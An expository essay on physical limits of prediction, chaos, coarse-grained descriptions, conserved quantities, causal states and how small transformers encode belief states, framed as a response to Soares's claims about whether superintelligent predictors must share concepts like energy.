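Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, ran Euler-type methods on the Sun and five outer planets, including Pluto, for 200,000 days. Under the ordinary method, the planets spiralled outwards. Under the implicit variant, they spiralled inwards, fell into the Sun and finally flew off. Two symplectic versions gave qualitatively correct orbits, even with much longer time steps, because a symplectic method follows, almost exactly, the true motion of a system with a slightly different energy function. The original system's energy therefore stays close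 to its starting value for a time that grows exponentially as the steps get shorter. This advantage disappears if the program varies the step length in the usual way.

Averaging over many runs doesn't fix a drift, because they all drift in the same direction. In *Conservative Integrators for a Toy Model of Weak Turbulence* (2016), a popular method that steadily adds energy produced heavily biased long-run averages, while methods that preserved the right quantities were reliable. If the apprentice's simulated helium doubled its energy, she would forecast a standard deviation of about 1,100 metres per second for particle 57 instead of 780.

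A related problem arises in machine-learned models of atoms. Some recent models predict the force on each atom directly instead of deriving it from an energy function, which typically makes them two to three times faster. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) found that such models can make simulations unstable. Without an energy function, nothing guarantees that the atoms will share energy equally on average, and in the simulations they did not. The paper recommends using direct forces together with forces derived from an energy function, which keeps nearly all of the extra speed.

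Errors in the laws can spoil forecasts even when drift isn't the cause. Frigg and colleagues compare the apprentice's model of a fish population with a junior colleague's, which is off by at most 0.5% of the pond's capacity per week. Both models started from the same 1,024 possible populations, and their forecasts overlapped fairly well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) replies that such errors are not, in general, as damaging as this example suggests. For helium, a slightly wrong law of collision would soon ruin any forecast of an individual atom's path. But if the wrong law still conserved energy, preserved volume and mixed the gas, the long-run forecast for particle 57 would hardly change.

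### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Any real predictor is part of the world it forecasts, unlike Laplace's intellect, which observes the world from outside. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, showed in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that being part of the world is enough to limit what a predictor can know. He gave a simpler treatment in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

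Wolpert starts from the set of all possible histories $u$ of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on this set. $X(u)$ is the way the device is set up in history $u$, including the question it considers, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, which is $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

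$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\big).$$

Every device fails to infer at least one quantity. To prove this, let $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer, and suppose the device is asked whether that answer will be "no". It is wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no". Adding a second device to handle the first one's failures doesn't help, because the pair counts as a single larger device, which also fails to infer some quantity. Wolpert also proves that if two devices can be set up independently, they can't both infer each other's answers.

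These theorems don't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and they apply even to devices with unlimited computing power, but they rule out rather little. Suppose an engineer asks a predictor whether the helium will be warmer than 30 °C at noon, and connects its answer to a heater that warms the gas past 30 °C only if the answer is "no". Either answer will be wrong. A predictor that reasons about energy fails in the same way as one that follows every atom, so the theorems give no reason to prefer coarse concepts. They also don't prevent a perfect forecast of the helium if the engineer disconnects the heater, or if the forecast comes from a second predictor whose answer controls nothing. In the Scientific American article *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that a limit of this kind had always seemed "pretty obvious",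 and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed.

Quantum mechanics restricts the data more severely. Suppose a predictor measures an air molecule's sideways position to within $\Delta x$. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, its sideways momentum is then uncertain by at least $\hbar/2\Delta x$, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. If the molecule has forward momentum $p$ and travels a distance $L$ to its next collision, this adds a sideways error of $L\hbar/(2p\,\Delta x)$. Measuring the position more finely makes the added error larger. If the two errors are independent, the best compromise leaves a total uncertainty of

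$$\sqrt{\frac{L\hbar}{p}} \approx 0.56 \text{ nanometres}$$

for a typical molecule at sea level, with $L = 66.3$ nanometres and $p = 2.2 \times 10^{-23}$ kilogram metres per second. This is larger than the molecule's effective diameter of 0.365 nanometres. The predictor therefore can't reliably say where the molecule will strike the next one, or even whether it will hit it. The classical estimate of about 13 predictable collisions was therefore far too generous.

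Vastola notes that quantum theory makes prediction easier for an ideal intellect in one way. The *wave function*, the complete quantum state of a system, obeys a linear equation, so a small error in it stays small. But no predictor inside the world can observe the wave function directly, and even an intellect that knew it could usually give only probabilities for the result of measuring particle 57's velocity.

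When a system's details can't be predicted, its coarse behavior can't always be predicted reliably either. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that the statistics of many simple chaotic systems are predictable even when their exact motion is not. In other systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even the best possible predictor may have only a few patterns to rely on.

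Chaos can amplify extremely small uncertainties to astronomical size. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other under gravity. They ran each of 1,212 starting arrangements until one body escaped, reversed all the velocities and checked whether the bodies returned to where they began. The fraction $f$ of runs that failed this test fell slowly as the numerical error per step, $\epsilon$, became smaller:

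$$\log_{10} f = 0.029 \log_{10}\epsilon + 0.15 .$$

They applied this to three black holes about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart, each with a million times the mass of the Sun. A parsec is about $10^{51}$ *Planck lengths*, the scale below which distance may lose its usual meaning. Setting $\epsilon = 10^{-51}$ gives $f \approx 0.047$. Predicting up to 5% of such systems therefore requires knowing their starting positions more precisely than the Planck length, so the researchers consider these systems fundamentally unpredictable. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, confirmed the 5% figure for systems without rotation. The figure rose to about 30% for black holes that start with typical orbital speeds, and to about 50% for systems as small as three grains of dust.

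This rules out forecasting the exact fate of those systems, at least if positions finer than the Planck length are unknowable or meaningless. The rest remain predictable in principle. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports islands of regular motion that persist even below the Planck length. A system that starts inside one ends the same way despite tiny disturbances. Statistical predictions also remain possible. Boekholt and colleagues compared how long the three bodies stayed together in their least and most accurate simulations. Individual systems often had very different lifetimes, but a standard test could not distinguish the two overall distributions of lifetimes. According to Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, the eventual fate of the most chaotic systems tends to depend on their total energy and angular momentum rather than their particular starting positions, as a gas's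 long-run behaviour depends on its conserved quantities.

### Which kinds of sharing survive

For the gas, the three cases support different answers to whether a capable predictor must share the engineer's concept of energy:

| Predictor | Recoverable | Mediating | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data, unlimited computing | yes, from the stored microstate | no | not required |
| Finite data, unlimited computing | yes, as probabilities for the energy | yes, for long-run forecasts of one or a few particles | not required |
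| Inside the world, making the best long-run forecast | yes, from the forecast | yes, for the same forecasts | not required by these limits |

In the first case, energy becomes mediating only if someone asks a question whose answer depends on energy alone, such as the gas's temperature, so the concept comes from the question. In the other two, energy is mediating because of how the gas behaves, whether or not anyone asks about it. With imprecise data, the set of probabilities $\rho(E)$ mediates, rather than a single value of the energy.

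Soares's claim in *A rough and incomplete review* (2023) that superintelligences must use energy "in some form" is broad enough to include the apprentice's averaged simulations. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and predicts that a superintelligence will "measure and track" conserved quantities such as energy. Chaos and imprecise data don't imply this, because the apprentice makes the same forecast without measuring or tracking energy. But she has to run an enormous number of exact simulations to do it, so the case for an explicit energy variable has to rest on how much computation those simulations require.

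## Useful summaries between the energy and the full state

Soares claimed that, for the distant future of a sealed gas, almost no forecasts lie between the energy-based one and perfect simulation. But people mostly forecast things that haven't settled down, such as tomorrow's weather, and some systems never settle the way a gas does. In both cases, there are useful summaries that contain more than the energy and far less than the microstate.

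### Before a gas settles

Suppose the left half of the litre of helium starts at 40 °C and the right half at 0 °C, with the same pressure throughout. A predictor given only the total energy would forecast a standard deviation of about 780 metres per second for each velocity component of any atom. Given both temperatures, it would correctly forecast 807 for atoms on the left and 753 for those on the right.

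This extra knowledge stays useful for a surprisingly long time. If heat moves only by conduction, the temperature difference across a box of width $\ell$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ in a time of about

$$\frac{\ell^2}{\pi^2 D},$$

where $D$ is the rate at which temperature differences diffuse, about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ square metres per second for helium. For a box 10 centimetres wide, this comes to about 6 seconds. The difference falls to about a thousandth of a degree in a minute, whereas an atom's direction becomes unpredictable within nanoseconds.

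The temperature difference lasts because energy is conserved. The extra energy on the left can't vanish, so it has to travel to the right by a random walk as atoms collide. The same applies to extra mass or momentum. A quantity that isn't conserved can disappear without travelling anywhere. For example, if more atoms in some small region move vertically than horizontally, a few collisions even this out in about a nanosecond. After that, the useful facts about the region are its mass, its energy and the three components of its momentum. Physicists call the densities of these quantities *hydrodynamic variables*.

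Each of them obeys an equation of the form

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot j,$$

where $u$ is the density and $j$ is the flow. It means that the amount in a region changes only when some crosses the boundary. In a still gas, heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the temperature gradient. Putting this into the equation gives $\partial T/\partial t = D\,\nabla^2 T$, which contains no individual atoms, so the present temperatures are enough to calculate the future ones. This is only approximately true. It fails when the temperature changes noticeably over the distance an atom travels between collisions, which is about 0.2 micrometres in helium.

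The total energy and the microstate are the two ends of a ladder of descriptions, which Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, set out for physical systems in general. For the helium, it looks roughly like this:

| Description | How many numbers | What it adds | How long the addition helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, volume and number of atoms | 3 | the long-run forecast | while the box stays sealed |
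| Mass, momentum and energy of each cubic millimetre | 5 million | currents and temperature differences | about a minute |
| Number of atoms in each small range of position and velocity | billions | uneven velocities within a region | about a nanosecond |
| Every position and velocity | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | the outcomes of individual collisions | a few nanoseconds, even with absurdly precise measurements |

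Weather programs use the second kind of description, with additions such as water vapour. They couldn't predict where it will rain from the total energy of the atmosphere.

*The conversation*, a LessWrong exchange about whether abstractions depend on goals, limits the claim that pressure, temperature and volume summarise a gas to earlier and later states "not too close together in time". For this box, a single temperature is a good summary only when the states are at least a minute or so apart. This time grows with the square of the width, so a box ten times wider would need a hundred times as long.

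### When a coarse description is closed

A coarse description is *closed* if the present macrostate predicts the next macrostate as well as the present microstate does. For every microstate,

$$P(\text{next macrostate} \mid \text{microstate}) = P(\text{next macrostate} \mid \text{macrostate}).$$

This requires all the microstates in a group to have the same chances of moving to each of the other groups.

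Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, apply the idea to the Ehrenfest model, in which molecules hop between two connected chambers. Each step selects one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability, which we can take to be one half. Two molecules have only four microstates. LR, for instance, means that the first molecule is on the left and the second is on the right. If the macrostate is the number of molecules on the right, the chances for the next step are:

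| Microstate | Number on the right | Next number is 0 | Next number is 1 | Next number is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LR | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| RL | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| RR | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

LR and RL have identical chances, so the number of molecules on the right is a closed description. Knowing which molecule is where would not improve a forecast of that number.

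Suppose a predictor records only whether the right chamber is empty. This puts LR, RL and RR in one group, "occupied". But the chance that the chamber is empty after the next step is 1/4 from LR or RL and zero from RR, so the description isn't closed. The predictor could do better by also using its previous record, because a chamber that was empty one step ago and is occupied now must contain exactly one molecule. To get a closed description, the predictor has to separate RR from LR and RL, which gives it the number of molecules in the right chamber again.

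With more molecules, the number on the left is clearly a summary between the energy and the microstate. If 40 molecules all start on the left, the expected number there after $t$ steps is $20 + 20 \times 0.975^t$, so the excess halves about every 27 steps. The long-run forecast leaves out this decline, and knowing all 40 positions predicts it no better than knowing the number on the left.

When a description is closed, a program can simulate the macrostates exactly without simulating the microstates. Rosas and colleagues give the example of models that forecast how refugees move between places. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each place is a closed description. The computation needed then depends mainly on the number of places, whereas simulating every person would take more computation for each person added. They also prove that a closed description is as good for control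 as for prediction, because choosing the microstate gives no more influence over future macrostates than choosing the macrostate does.

Many descriptions of the same system can be closed, meaning that more detail about the system wouldn't improve forecasts of the description itself. Shalizi and Moore point out that we could put every microstate into a single group and correctly predict that the system will stay in it. In the two-molecule model, the position of the first molecule is also closed, because its chance of moving is 1/4 wherever the second one is. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walker on a network with two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty. The identity of the walker's community is closed, and so is the community's size, which is a coarser description.

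Descriptions of real gases are only approximately closed. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, explains how physicists derive them. They split the probability distribution over microstates into a relevant part $\rho_r$, which they want to keep, and an irrelevant part $\rho_{ir}$. The relevant part then obeys an exact equation, which for a start at time zero has the form

$$\frac{\partial \rho_r(t)}{\partial t} = F\rho_{ir}(0) + \int_0^t G(t')\,\rho_r(t-t')\,dt'.$$

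The first term is the effect of the details discarded at the start. The second contains the relevant part's history, which still matters because it has affected the details. The equation becomes closed if the first term is negligible and the memory $G$ fades much faster than $\rho_r$ changes. In the helium, a few collisions remove most of the memory, while the temperatures take seconds to change. Many philosophers criticize such methods, but te Vrugt (2021) notes that physicists use them to predict the approach to equilibrium very successfully.

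The first term can also be decisive, as in the physicist Erwin Hahn's spin-echo experiment. Many nuclear spins in a magnetic field start in step but rotate at slightly different rates, so they drift apart and their combined signal dies away. A radio pulse then brings them back into step, and the signal returns. A predictor that kept only the combined signal would not have predicted its return. Robertson argues that the method should be expected to fail here because its conditions don't hold. His only explanation for why such cases are rare is that "nature is kind".

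### Conserved quantities that are easy to miss

Some conserved quantities are much less obvious than energy or momentum. One of Rosas and colleagues' examples is a ring of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contained an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0. Each old value counts towards three new ones. Because three is odd, a ring that starts with an odd number of 1s always has an odd number.

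Something similar happens in a gas confined to a tube so narrow that its atoms can't pass each other. When two atoms of equal mass collide head-on, they must either keep their velocities or swap them to conserve momentum and energy. Since they can't pass through each other, they swap. Collisions with the ends of the tube only reverse an atom's direction, so the collection of speeds in the gas never changes.

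Suppose every atom in the tube starts at 780 metres per second, some moving left and some right. A predictor given only the energy would forecast a bell curve of velocities with a standard deviation of 780, which gives about a 5% chance of a speed above 1,560, but every atom will always move at 780. The sum of the fourth powers of the velocities is also conserved, and here it is only a third of what the bell curve implies. This sum is an example of the "double-energy" that Soares doubted a cleverer predictor would find, a quantity that improves on energy.

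Physicists came across this kind of order in the 1950s at Los Alamos. Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, with Mary Tsingou as programmer, simulated a chain of up to 64 masses with slightly non-linear springs between neighbours. They put all the energy into the chain's slowest wave and expected it to spread evenly among all the waves. Instead, it moved among the slowest few, and then almost all of it returned to the wave where it had started.

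The *Toda chain*, which Morikazu Toda introduced in 1967, helps to explain this. Its springs store an energy of $e^{-r} + r - 1$ when they stretch by $r$. In 1974 Michel Hénon and Hermann Flaschka found that the chain has as many independent conserved quantities as masses. For unit masses on a ring, with positions $q_j$ and momenta $p_j$, one of them is

$$\sum_j \left[\tfrac13 p_j^3 + (p_j + p_{j+1})\,e^{-(q_{j+1}-q_j)}\right].$$

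With suitable units, one version of the Los Alamos chain has the same spring energy as the Toda chain up to the cubic term. It therefore nearly conserves the same quantities for a long time, which few people would guess from watching the masses move. In much longer simulations, its energy eventually spreads out. A predictor therefore needs many conserved quantities to forecast over intermediate times, but far fewer for the very distant future.

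The usual forecast for such a system is the *generalized Gibbs ensemble*, which Marcos Rigol and colleagues proposed in 2007. It is the maximum-entropy distribution that takes every relevant conserved quantity $Q_k$ into account:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k Q_k(x)\Big),$$

with each $\lambda_k$ chosen so that the average of $Q_k$ matches its starting value. If energy is the only such quantity, this reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann distribution. Experiments also show that real matter can behave this way. In 2006 Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss set groups of rubidium atoms swinging against each other in very thin tubes made of light, and found no noticeable approach to equilibrium after thousands of collisions. In 2015 Tim Langen and colleagues found that another nearly one-dimensional gas relaxed to a state that a generalized Gibbs ensemble describes.

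Definitions of equilibrium can allow for this. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defines it only after fixing the energy and any other large-scale conserved quantities. Usually, a single macrostate then takes up more than 99.99% of the remaining volume. But this definition doesn't specify which quantities are conserved, and a predictor that missed some would make confident but wrong forecasts. More data or computation might reveal the missing quantities.

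### Two kinds of argon

There can also be a conserved quantity that no existing instrument can detect. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) imagines two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, that behave identically except that A2 dissolves in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. A box holds A1 on the left of a partition and an equal amount of A2 on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition, and the gases mix.

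A chemist who has never heard of Whifnium will think that nothing has changed. One who knows about the two kinds will say that the entropy has risen. The entropy of a macrostate is $k \ln W$, where $W$ is the volume of all its microstates. Each atom started in a known half of the box and can now be anywhere in it. This doubles $W$ once for each of the $N$ atoms, so the entropy rises by

$$\Delta S = k \ln 2^N = Nk \ln 2 .$$

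The atoms follow the same paths whichever chemist is watching, but the informed chemist can use the difference between A1 and A2 to extract work. She puts a Whifnium piston next to the partition, then removes the partition. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is equal on both sides, so it exerts no net force. A1 can't get through, so it pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box, while heat flows in from outside to keep the temperature constant. For a litre of argon at atmospheric pressure, this gives about 35 joules. A second piston, made of an imaginary element that lets only A1 through, gives another 35 joules from the expansion of A2. The total, 70 joules, equals $T\Delta S$.

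The uninformed chemist sees heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work while the argon seems to stay the same, which looks like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. According to Jaynes, neither chemist has assigned the wrong entropy. Unlike energy, which is a property of the microstate, entropy is a property of the group that someone has put the microstate into. A third chemist who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could produce an apparent violation that would puzzle both of them. Jaynes therefore advises anyone who sees an apparent violation to look for a variable they have overlooked.

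McGlynn (2025) recommends this account to physics teachers and says it seems largely forgotten. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) likewise concludes that whether mixing changes the entropy depends on whether it loses information.

Knowing about A1 and A2 doesn't change the forecast for the pressure, the temperature or the velocity of a numbered atom. Jaynes notes that the old description still correctly predicts every experiment that doesn't use the new elements. The distinction between A1 and A2 matters only to a predictor that has Whifnium or expects the gas to come into contact with it. Two very capable predictors with different tools could therefore both be right while grouping the same microstates differently.

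### Whether the observer or the dynamics chooses the groups

Robertson quotes several philosophers who think that coarse-graining reflects only the observer. Michael Redhead called it one of the "most deceitful artifices" he had come across in theoretical physics. Adolf Grünbaum objected that when physicists average a probability distribution over small cells, the resulting rise in entropy depends on a human choice of cell size. If physics doesn't determine how to group the gas's states, different minds might have no reason to group them the same way. The gas would then be a poor example of a natural abstraction, although it is usually the best one available.

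Robertson rejects the argument, common among physicists, that coarse-graining is justified because instruments have limited precision. Grouping states by what an instrument can distinguish may not give a closed description, as with the empty and occupied chambers. Physicists also don't use a microscope's resolution when they derive their equations, so better microscopes probably wouldn't change those equations.

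Robertson's defence is that a good coarse-graining discards details that don't affect how the remaining quantities change. Most summaries fail this test. For example, the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge is well defined, but forecasting its movement requires following the individual people. The dynamics determine whether a summary passes, regardless of what the observer chooses.

I think this answers the objection that the groups are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a predictor has to use them. Robertson argues that statistical mechanics would still be worth having even if we knew every atom's starting state and had a powerful enough computer, because a mass of atomic detail would hide the regularities and explain little. That is a reason to use statistical mechanics for explanation, but a perfect simulator built only to forecast could do without it.

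Shalizi and Moore object to treating entropy as purely a matter of ignorance. They joke that, on this view, an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Jaynes answered this kind of objection by saying that the number of fish you catch is an objective fact, even though it depends on what you know about fish. The argon example supports Jaynes about work, since the informed chemist gets more of it. But the mixing happens whether or not anyone knows about it, as Shalizi and Moore argue.

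Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are both subjective and objective. The observer chooses which variables to watch. If these don't predict their own future as well as possible, the observer must add variables and split the groups of microstates further until they do. Shalizi and Moore show that there is only one coarsest way to do this. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* similarly describes entropy as an objective answer to a question that interests humans.

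In the two-molecule model, a predictor that starts by tracking whether the right chamber is empty ends up tracking the number of molecules there. One that starts by tracking the first molecule's position doesn't need to add anything, because that position is already closed. Neither description can be worked out from the other. If one molecule is on the right, it could be either of them, and knowing that the first molecule is on the right doesn't reveal whether the second is there too. So predictors that start by tracking different things need not end up with the same concepts, even when the dynamics are the same and both descriptions are closed.

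### What is left of the claim

Soares's claim holds for one particle in a chaotic, isolated gas if the gas has evened out and the predictor knows every conserved quantity that matters for the forecast. In most other systems, a better predictor can forecast much more accurately by using local densities instead of the energy, or by finding a conserved quantity that others have missed.

This matters for Soares's hope that trees and windows might be somewhat like energy. A tree is far from equilibrium, and its total energy is almost no help in predicting whether it will be standing next year. The concept of a tree is more like the number of molecules in a chamber. Predictors used to answer similar questions over similar periods could share it, if it belongs to a description that is nearly closed. Checking this for a real tree would be difficult. Rosas and colleagues warn that their theory is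 hard to apply to data from large systems, because it requires estimating which histories lead to the same forecast.

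## The smallest summary that every best predictor must contain

Two predictors of the two-molecule model can end up with different concepts because they observe different things. If two predictors observe the same thing and both forecast its whole future as well as possible, their memories must both contain the same summary of the past, the smallest one that still gives the best forecasts.

### Sufficient statistics and causal states

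Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times, and a predictor that knows nothing else about the coin wants to forecast later tosses. The order of the heads and tails makes no difference, so every record with 63 heads leads to the same forecast. The number of heads is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, meaning a summary that predicts a target as well as the full data do. If $\eta(x)$ is the summary of the data $x$, then

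$$P(\text{target} \mid x) = P(\text{target} \mid \eta(x)).$$

A sufficient statistic can contain useless detail. For example, the number of heads together with the result of the first toss is also sufficient, and so is the whole record. The number of heads alone is *minimal*, because anyone can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* points out that if a predictor doesn't use a sufficient statistic, some predictor that does will beat it.

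For a sequence that unfolds over time, the data are its past and the target is its whole future. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* traces the idea of measuring a system's complexity by the least information that the best forecasts need to Peter Grassberger in 1986. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young gave this information a definite form. They put two pasts $x$ and $x'$ in the same group if

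$$P(\text{future} = f \mid x) = P(\text{future} = f \mid x') \quad \text{for every possible future } f.$$

Each group is a *causal state*. In the sequence 010101…, for example, all pasts that end in 0 form one causal state, and those that end in 1 form the other.

A predictor that knows the causal state can update it without going back to the full past. If two pasts give the same probabilities to all futures, this includes the futures that begin with a 1. So if a 1 comes next, the two extended pasts still give the same probabilities to everything after it, and they belong to the same new causal state.

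### Why every best summary contains the causal state

The main theorem comes from Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*. Suppose a predictor remembers only a summary $r = \eta(x)$ of the past. It has to make the same forecast for all the pasts that share this summary, and the best it can do is to average their individual forecasts:

$$P(f \mid r) = \sum_x P(x \mid r)\,P(f \mid x).$$

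Averaging forecasts that differ adds uncertainty, in that the entropy of the average is higher than the average of the entropies. For example, averaging a forecast that is certain of heads with one that is certain of tails gives a 50% chance of each, which raises the entropy from zero to one bit.

Now suppose that the summary predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Then no value of $r$ can cover pasts with different forecasts, because the averaging would make the predictions worse. All the pasts that share a value of $r$ must therefore belong to a single causal state, which we can call $g(r)$. If $\epsilon(x)$ is the causal state of the past $x$, this means that

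$$\epsilon(x) = g(\eta(x)).$$

The causal state is a function of the summary, which is what we wanted to prove. (The only exceptions are pasts that have zero probability.)

If two best predictors use the summaries $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, there are functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ such that $g_1(\eta_1(x)) = g_2(\eta_2(x)) = \epsilon(x)$, so either summary determines the same causal state, even if the two store very different things. The causal state also takes the least memory of any such summary, because a function of a variable can't have more entropy than the variable itself. Any such summary that takes equally little memory is the causal state relabeled. Shalizi and Moore used this uniqueness to show that a macrostate has only one coarsest refinement that fully predicts its own future.

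In the terms of the gas example, the causal state is recoverable and mediating for every best predictor, but it need not be explicit. The function $g$ can also be very complicated. For example, a predictor that stores the entire past satisfies the theorem, but extracting the causal state from its records could be as hard as making the forecast.

### The even process

The *even process* is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s between consecutive 0s is always even, as in 0110011110. It has two causal states. In state E, the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A 0 keeps the process in E, and a 1 moves it to state O. In O, the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd, and the next digit is always 1, which returns the process to E.

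Half of all visits to E lead to O, and O always leads straight back. The process is therefore in O half as often as in E, which gives probabilities of $2/3$ for E and $1/3$ for O. The memory that the best predictor needs is the entropy of these two probabilities:

$$-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 = \log_2 3 - \tfrac23 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

A predictor could instead count the 1s since the last 0. The count also gives the best forecasts, but storing it takes about 2.918 bits on average, exactly two more than storing only its parity (whether it is odd or even). As the theorem requires, we can compute the parity from the count.

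A predictor that sees only a fixed number of recent digits does worse, however large that number is. If its window contains a 0, it can count the 1s after the last 0 and find the parity. But one in 32 ten-digit windows contains only 1s, and then the parity depends on digits outside the window. The predictor's best estimate is then a two-thirds chance that the process is in E, the same as with no data. With 20 digits, this happens in one window in 1,024, and the probability keeps falling as the window grows but never reaches zero.

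Predicting the even process requires knowing a parity that no fixed number of recent digits defines, though storing that parity doesn't take much memory. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the same 0.918 bits for the causal states of the *golden mean process*, in which the digit after a 0 is always 1 and the digit after a 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last digit is enough to predict that process as well as possible.

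### What trained transformers encode

By the theorem, a perfect predictor's memory determines the causal state, but a trained network isn't perfect, and it could store the information in a form that is very hard to decode. To find out whether networks store the causal state, and in what form, researchers have trained them on sequences whose causal states are known.

Most of these sequences come from a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol, or *token*, at each step. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is a *belief state*. If $b$ is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of chances of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting the token $x$, then Bayes's rule gives the new belief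 as

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries. For the even process, an observer with no data starts with a belief of $(2/3, 1/3)$ for E and O. A 1 changes this to $(1/2, 1/2)$, a second 1 changes it back, and the first 0 makes the observer certain of E. When the machine is as small as possible, different beliefs imply different forecasts, so tracking the belief amounts to tracking the causal state.

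In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next token of such sequences. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state, and each state emits its own most likely letter with 85% probability. An observer never becomes certain of the state. The observer's possible beliefs form a fractal of infinitely many points inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

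The network held 64 numbers at each position in the sequence. The best linear map from these numbers to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal appeared gradually as the network trained. The map still reproduced it when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a similar shuffling test on pre-trained language models, because a flexible enough linear map might fit any target.

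A second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-token forecasts with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. So the network had kept information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one. This is more surprising in a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens, than it would be in a *recurrent* network, which reads tokens one at a time and can't recover what it has dropped. The pattern was visible only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

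The theorem doesn't require the encoding to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the same sequence perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Ordinary training therefore seems to favour a simple encoding, for reasons the theorem doesn't explain.

The theorem also doesn't specify how a network computes its belief. Bayes's rule updates the belief one token at a time, while a transformer's attention layer combines all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3-type data. They found that the attention layer adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if each were independent evidence, and that the corrections shrink exponentially with distance. Together they produce a different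 fractal from the correct one, which appears only after the processing step that follows attention.

### Quantum encodings

Some sequences have infinitely many causal states that fit into a few numbers, but not as probabilities over any finite set of hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on two of these. In one, the Bloch Walk, the tokens are the digits 0 to 3 and the best predictor's memory is a point in a disc. The point starts at the centre, and the first digit pushes it up, down, right or left. Its height $z$ and horizontal position $x$ then determine the chances of the next digit. With the settings used in the experiment,

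$$P(0) = \tfrac14(1 + 0.27z), \qquad P(1) = \tfrac14(1 - 0.27z),$$

and the chances of 2 and 3 depend on $x$ in the same way. A 0 at the start moves the point to $z = 0.27$, which raises the chance of another 0 from 25% to about 27%.

The disc is a slice through the possible states of a *qubit*, the basic unit of quantum memory, and the point moves as a qubit's state does when measured. One qubit could therefore generate the sequence, while a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states. The experiment used no quantum hardware. The networks ran on ordinary computers, which can store the two coordinates as decimals. No finite quantum system can generate the other sequence, the Moon process. It needs a "post-quantum" theory, a mathematical generalization of quantum theory, but its memory is also a point with two coordinates.

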